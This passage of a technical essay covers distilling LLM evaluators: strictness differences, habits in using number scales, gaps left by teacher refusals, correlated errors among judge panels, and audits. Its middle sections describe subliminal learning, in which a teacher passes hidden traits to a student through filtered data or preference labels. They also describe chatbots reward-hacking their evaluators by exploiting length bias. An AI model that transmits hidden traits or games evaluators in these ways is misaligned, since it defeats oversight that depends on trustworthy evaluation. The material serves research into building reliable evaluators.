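A student's strictness can also differ from its teacher's. *Judging the Judges* (2024), which is older than the paper on length with the same main title and unrelated to it, assumes that a judge gives the right verdict with probability *P*c and otherwise calls the answer correct with probability *P*+. The judge accepts wrong answers at a rate of (1 − *P*c)*P*+ and rejects right ones at a rate of (1 − *P*c)(1 − *P*+). The last two columns below follow from the paper's estimates.

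| Judge | *P*c | *P*+ | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 4% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 26% | 4% |

JudgeLM was trained on GPT-4's judgements, but most of its errors are correct answers it rejected, while most of GPT-4's are wrong answers it accepted. This may be because JudgeLM learned to score pairs of answers and this test required a different kind of verdict. Whatever the reason, a builder has to measure the student's strictness separately from the teacher's, on the task the student will do.

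### Habits in using number scales

A judge's score should depend on how the rubric defines each number. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested whether it does by reversing the scale, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent" and the descriptions stayed the same. They converted each reversed score *s* back with 6 − *s* and compared it with the judge's normal score. They also had each judge repeat the normal test to allow for ordinary inconsistency.

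In 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, scores agreed less when the scale was reversed than when the test was simply repeated. On a set of summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when it repeated the normal test, but only 80.8% when the scale was reversed. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 86.2% to 81.9%. Judged by the reversed test alone, the two models would seem about equally reliable, although Gemma is much more sensitive to the direction of the scale.

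As a remedy, the researchers propose averaging the two scores. If a judge gives 4 on the normal scale and 3 on the reversed one (also 3 when converted), the average is 3.5. Averaging did not reduce agreement with human judgements, but it doubles the number of calls to the judge.

The study covers only judges, but a student could easily acquire the same habit if 5 is always the best score in its training data, because it can learn to score without using the stated meanings of the numbers. A builder could use a program to create additional training records with the scale reversed. As with swapped answers, this would teach the student to follow the instructions but wouldn't correct the teacher's original scores.

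### What refusals leave out

A teacher may refuse to judge harmful material, or the provider's filter may block the request before the teacher sees it. Biskupski and Kleber had to exclude three OpenAI reasoning models (o1, o1-mini and o3-mini) from their comparison because content filters blocked so many of the harmful examples. GPT-4o, Gemini and particularly Llama 3.3 70B also sometimes refused such tasks, and the researchers counted these refusals as formatting errors. Aruta and colleagues lost a few items to a cloud provider's safety filter even though their task was translating technical requirements.

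In a training set, a format check would delete the records where the teacher refused to give a judgement. Suppose that 400 of 10,000 records concern harmful material and that 100 of those are severe. If the teacher refuses 80 of the severe cases and 30 of the others, the builder loses 1.1% of the data, which looks like an ordinary rate of formatting errors. But only 20 severe cases are left, so the student has few examples of the material that a safety evaluator most needs to recognise.

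Asking the teacher again would mainly recover borderline cases. If the builder leaves refusals in the training data, SFT teaches the student to refuse too. It is better to count refusals by topic before the format check and fill the gaps with verdicts from humans or another teacher. An open-weight teacher avoids the provider's filter but may still refuse, as Llama 3.3 did. Most of the models Biskupski and Kleber tested judged harmful material reliably, so a builder should be able to find a substitute.

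### Subliminal learning

A teacher can also pass on traits unrelated to the content of its output. Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher to love owls, have it continue sequences of numbers, and discard any output that contains anything other than numbers. A student trained on the numbers, without the instruction, often comes to name owls as its favourite animal.

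Reading the data would not reveal such a trait. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found a possible way to detect it. They compared the changes the data would make to a model with the direction in the teacher's internal activity that produces the trait. Someone buying judgements through an API can't see that activity.

#### Does the student need the same base model?

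Cloud and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning from numbers requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. Later evidence mostly supports this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between OLMo and Qwen, two open-weight families. But Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models, and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found statistically significant transfer between small models with different starting weights and architectures.

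The training method matters too. Many builders use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect depends on this method. Feng and colleagues trained students on data from a teacher that favoured cats. The student with the smallest LoRA addition named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained on the same data. But limiting the student's changes in other ways also strengthened the effect, and with far more data it appeared without LoRA, so they reject the idea that LoRA alone is responsible.

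Critiques are ordinary prose, so a variant called phantom transfer is more relevant to them than transfer through number sequences. In phantom transfer, a teacher with a preference, for instance for the United Kingdom, answers everyday requests, and filters remove every answer that refers to it. Students from other model families can still acquire the preference, but follow-up work found that the remaining text contains subtle traces of it that people and language models can often identify.

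The purely hidden route is therefore probably weak when a GPT model teaches a Llama or Mistral student. A preference that shows faintly in the wording of thousands of critiques could still pass to the student, like any other systematic error. The hidden route matters more for methods such as RM-OPD, in which teacher and student are copies of one base model.

#### From the evaluator to the next model

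A judge can pass a trait to a student through its verdicts alone. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student wrote number sequences, and a judge with a favourite animal chose the best and worst of every five. Training the student on these choices increased its preference for that animal, and training it on the reversed choices reduced that preference. The effect was clear for cats and lions but weak for pandas.

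Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect when students learned from a judge's scores during reinforcement learning. They detected the trait in 17 of 46 usable settings. The shifts were small, but judges that favoured rude or harsh answers could also influence how students answered. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family.

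In both studies, the judge and student shared a base model, and the judge based its score on the probability it assigned to the text. Evaluators that write out a verdict may behave differently. Still, it would be prudent not to train a chatbot against an evaluator built from the same base model.

### When evaluators share a teacher

Agreement between several evaluators, which developers often treat as a sign that a verdict is right, is weak evidence if the evaluators all learned from one teacher. A systematic error in the teacher's judgements reaches every one of them. For example, the three classifiers that Huang and colleagues trained on Prometheus's data gave very similar scores despite their different designs.

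Evaluators with different teachers also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of more than 350 models cited by Kohli, found that on some benchmarks models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time. Adding more judges soon stops helping, because if their errors have an average correlation of *r*, even an unlimited number of judges provides no more information than 1 ÷ *r* independent ones. At the correlation of 0.39 in Kohli's panel, that limit is about 2.6 judges. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

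Ignoring the errors that judges share can change a conclusion. Hossain and colleagues compared a statistical test that treats every judge's vote as separate evidence with one that counts each item once. In up to 28% of comparisons, the difference between two systems was significant only under the first test. They also trained two Qwen judges that differed only in their random seed. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, so the second copy added almost no information.

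#### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that no analysis of the evaluators' scores can determine how large their shared error is. Suppose three evaluators give an answer 8, 8 and 9. The answer may deserve about 8, or it may deserve 5 and all three may overrate it by about three points. The scores are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires information from outside the panel.

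The problem grows when a model is trained using the evaluators' verdicts as rewards. In the long-answer example, the student evaluator was wrong on 12.5% of pairs. A chatbot rewarded according to that evaluator's verdicts will learn to write longer answers, including longer wrong ones. If the worse answer becomes the longer one in half of all pairs, the evaluator's error rate will rise to 50%.

Afrin and Shihab give an upper limit for a simpler case, in which a system generates *K* answers and keeps the one with the highest average score from the panel. Apart from any error that is the same for every answer to the question, the panel overrates the chosen answer by at most √(2*v* log *K*) on average, where *v* describes the spread of the panel's average error. The limit is 2.1√*v* for 10 answers and 3.7√*v* for 1,000, so generating more answers can lead the system to choose one that the panel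 overrates by more. Averaging more evaluators reduces *v* only to the extent that their errors differ.

Combining different kinds of model helps somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight judges to a panel of six frontier models, the panel's information rose from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest models alone.

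### What filters catch and what an audit adds

The filters that builders commonly use work best on random errors and on the few systematic ones for which a specific test exists.

| Error | What catches some of it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Majority vote, labels | Slips that happen to match a wrong label |
| Position bias | Judging in both orders | Other biases that don't depend on order |
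| Length bias | Labels from an answer key | Cases where human labels share the bias |
| Invented flaws | Comparison with a human critique | Flaws in critiques that only a label filter has checked |
| Missed errors | An answer key or a correct reference | Misconceptions shared with a second model |
| Strictness or leniency | Labels for both good and bad answers | Consistent errors, if a similar model does the checking |
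| Scale habits | Scoring again with the scale reversed | A bias that is the same in both directions |
| Refusals | Counting them by topic | The missing cases, until someone adds them |
| Hidden traits | Choosing a student from another family | Traces in the wording of the critiques |

An audit with fresh human labels provides outside information that agreement between models can't. In the example with 10,000 verdicts, a random sample of 200 would contain about 20 errors whether they were scattered or concentrated. Two or three of those errors would involve a longer wrong answer if they were scattered, and all of them would if they were concentrated. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so the builder has to read the errors and sort them by kind.

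*Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) recommends looking for both missed and invented findings, and checking whether errors vary with prompt wording, input length or type of concept. Systematic errors are the most useful to find, because one change can fix many of them.

The sample should include verdicts on which all the models agree. Disagreements contain more errors per label, but a sample of disagreements alone would miss the mistakes that every model makes. A stronger model cannot fully replace people in checking the verdicts. Afrin and Shihab show that if one model's scores serve as the standard, its random errors cannot be distinguished from errors shared by all the evaluators. Their correction needs two standards with independent errors, such as an answer key and a separate judge.

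Human labels need checking too. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels in existing datasets. When language models contradicted a label with more than 95% confidence, the label was wrong over two-thirds of the time. In Aruta and colleagues' audit, the two experts first disagreed on three translations. After discussion, they accepted two of them, overturning a stricter reading that the automated judges had shared. Rechecking human labels is therefore worthwhile, but it should include some labels that the models agree with, because checking only the disputed ones can change labels only in the models' favour.
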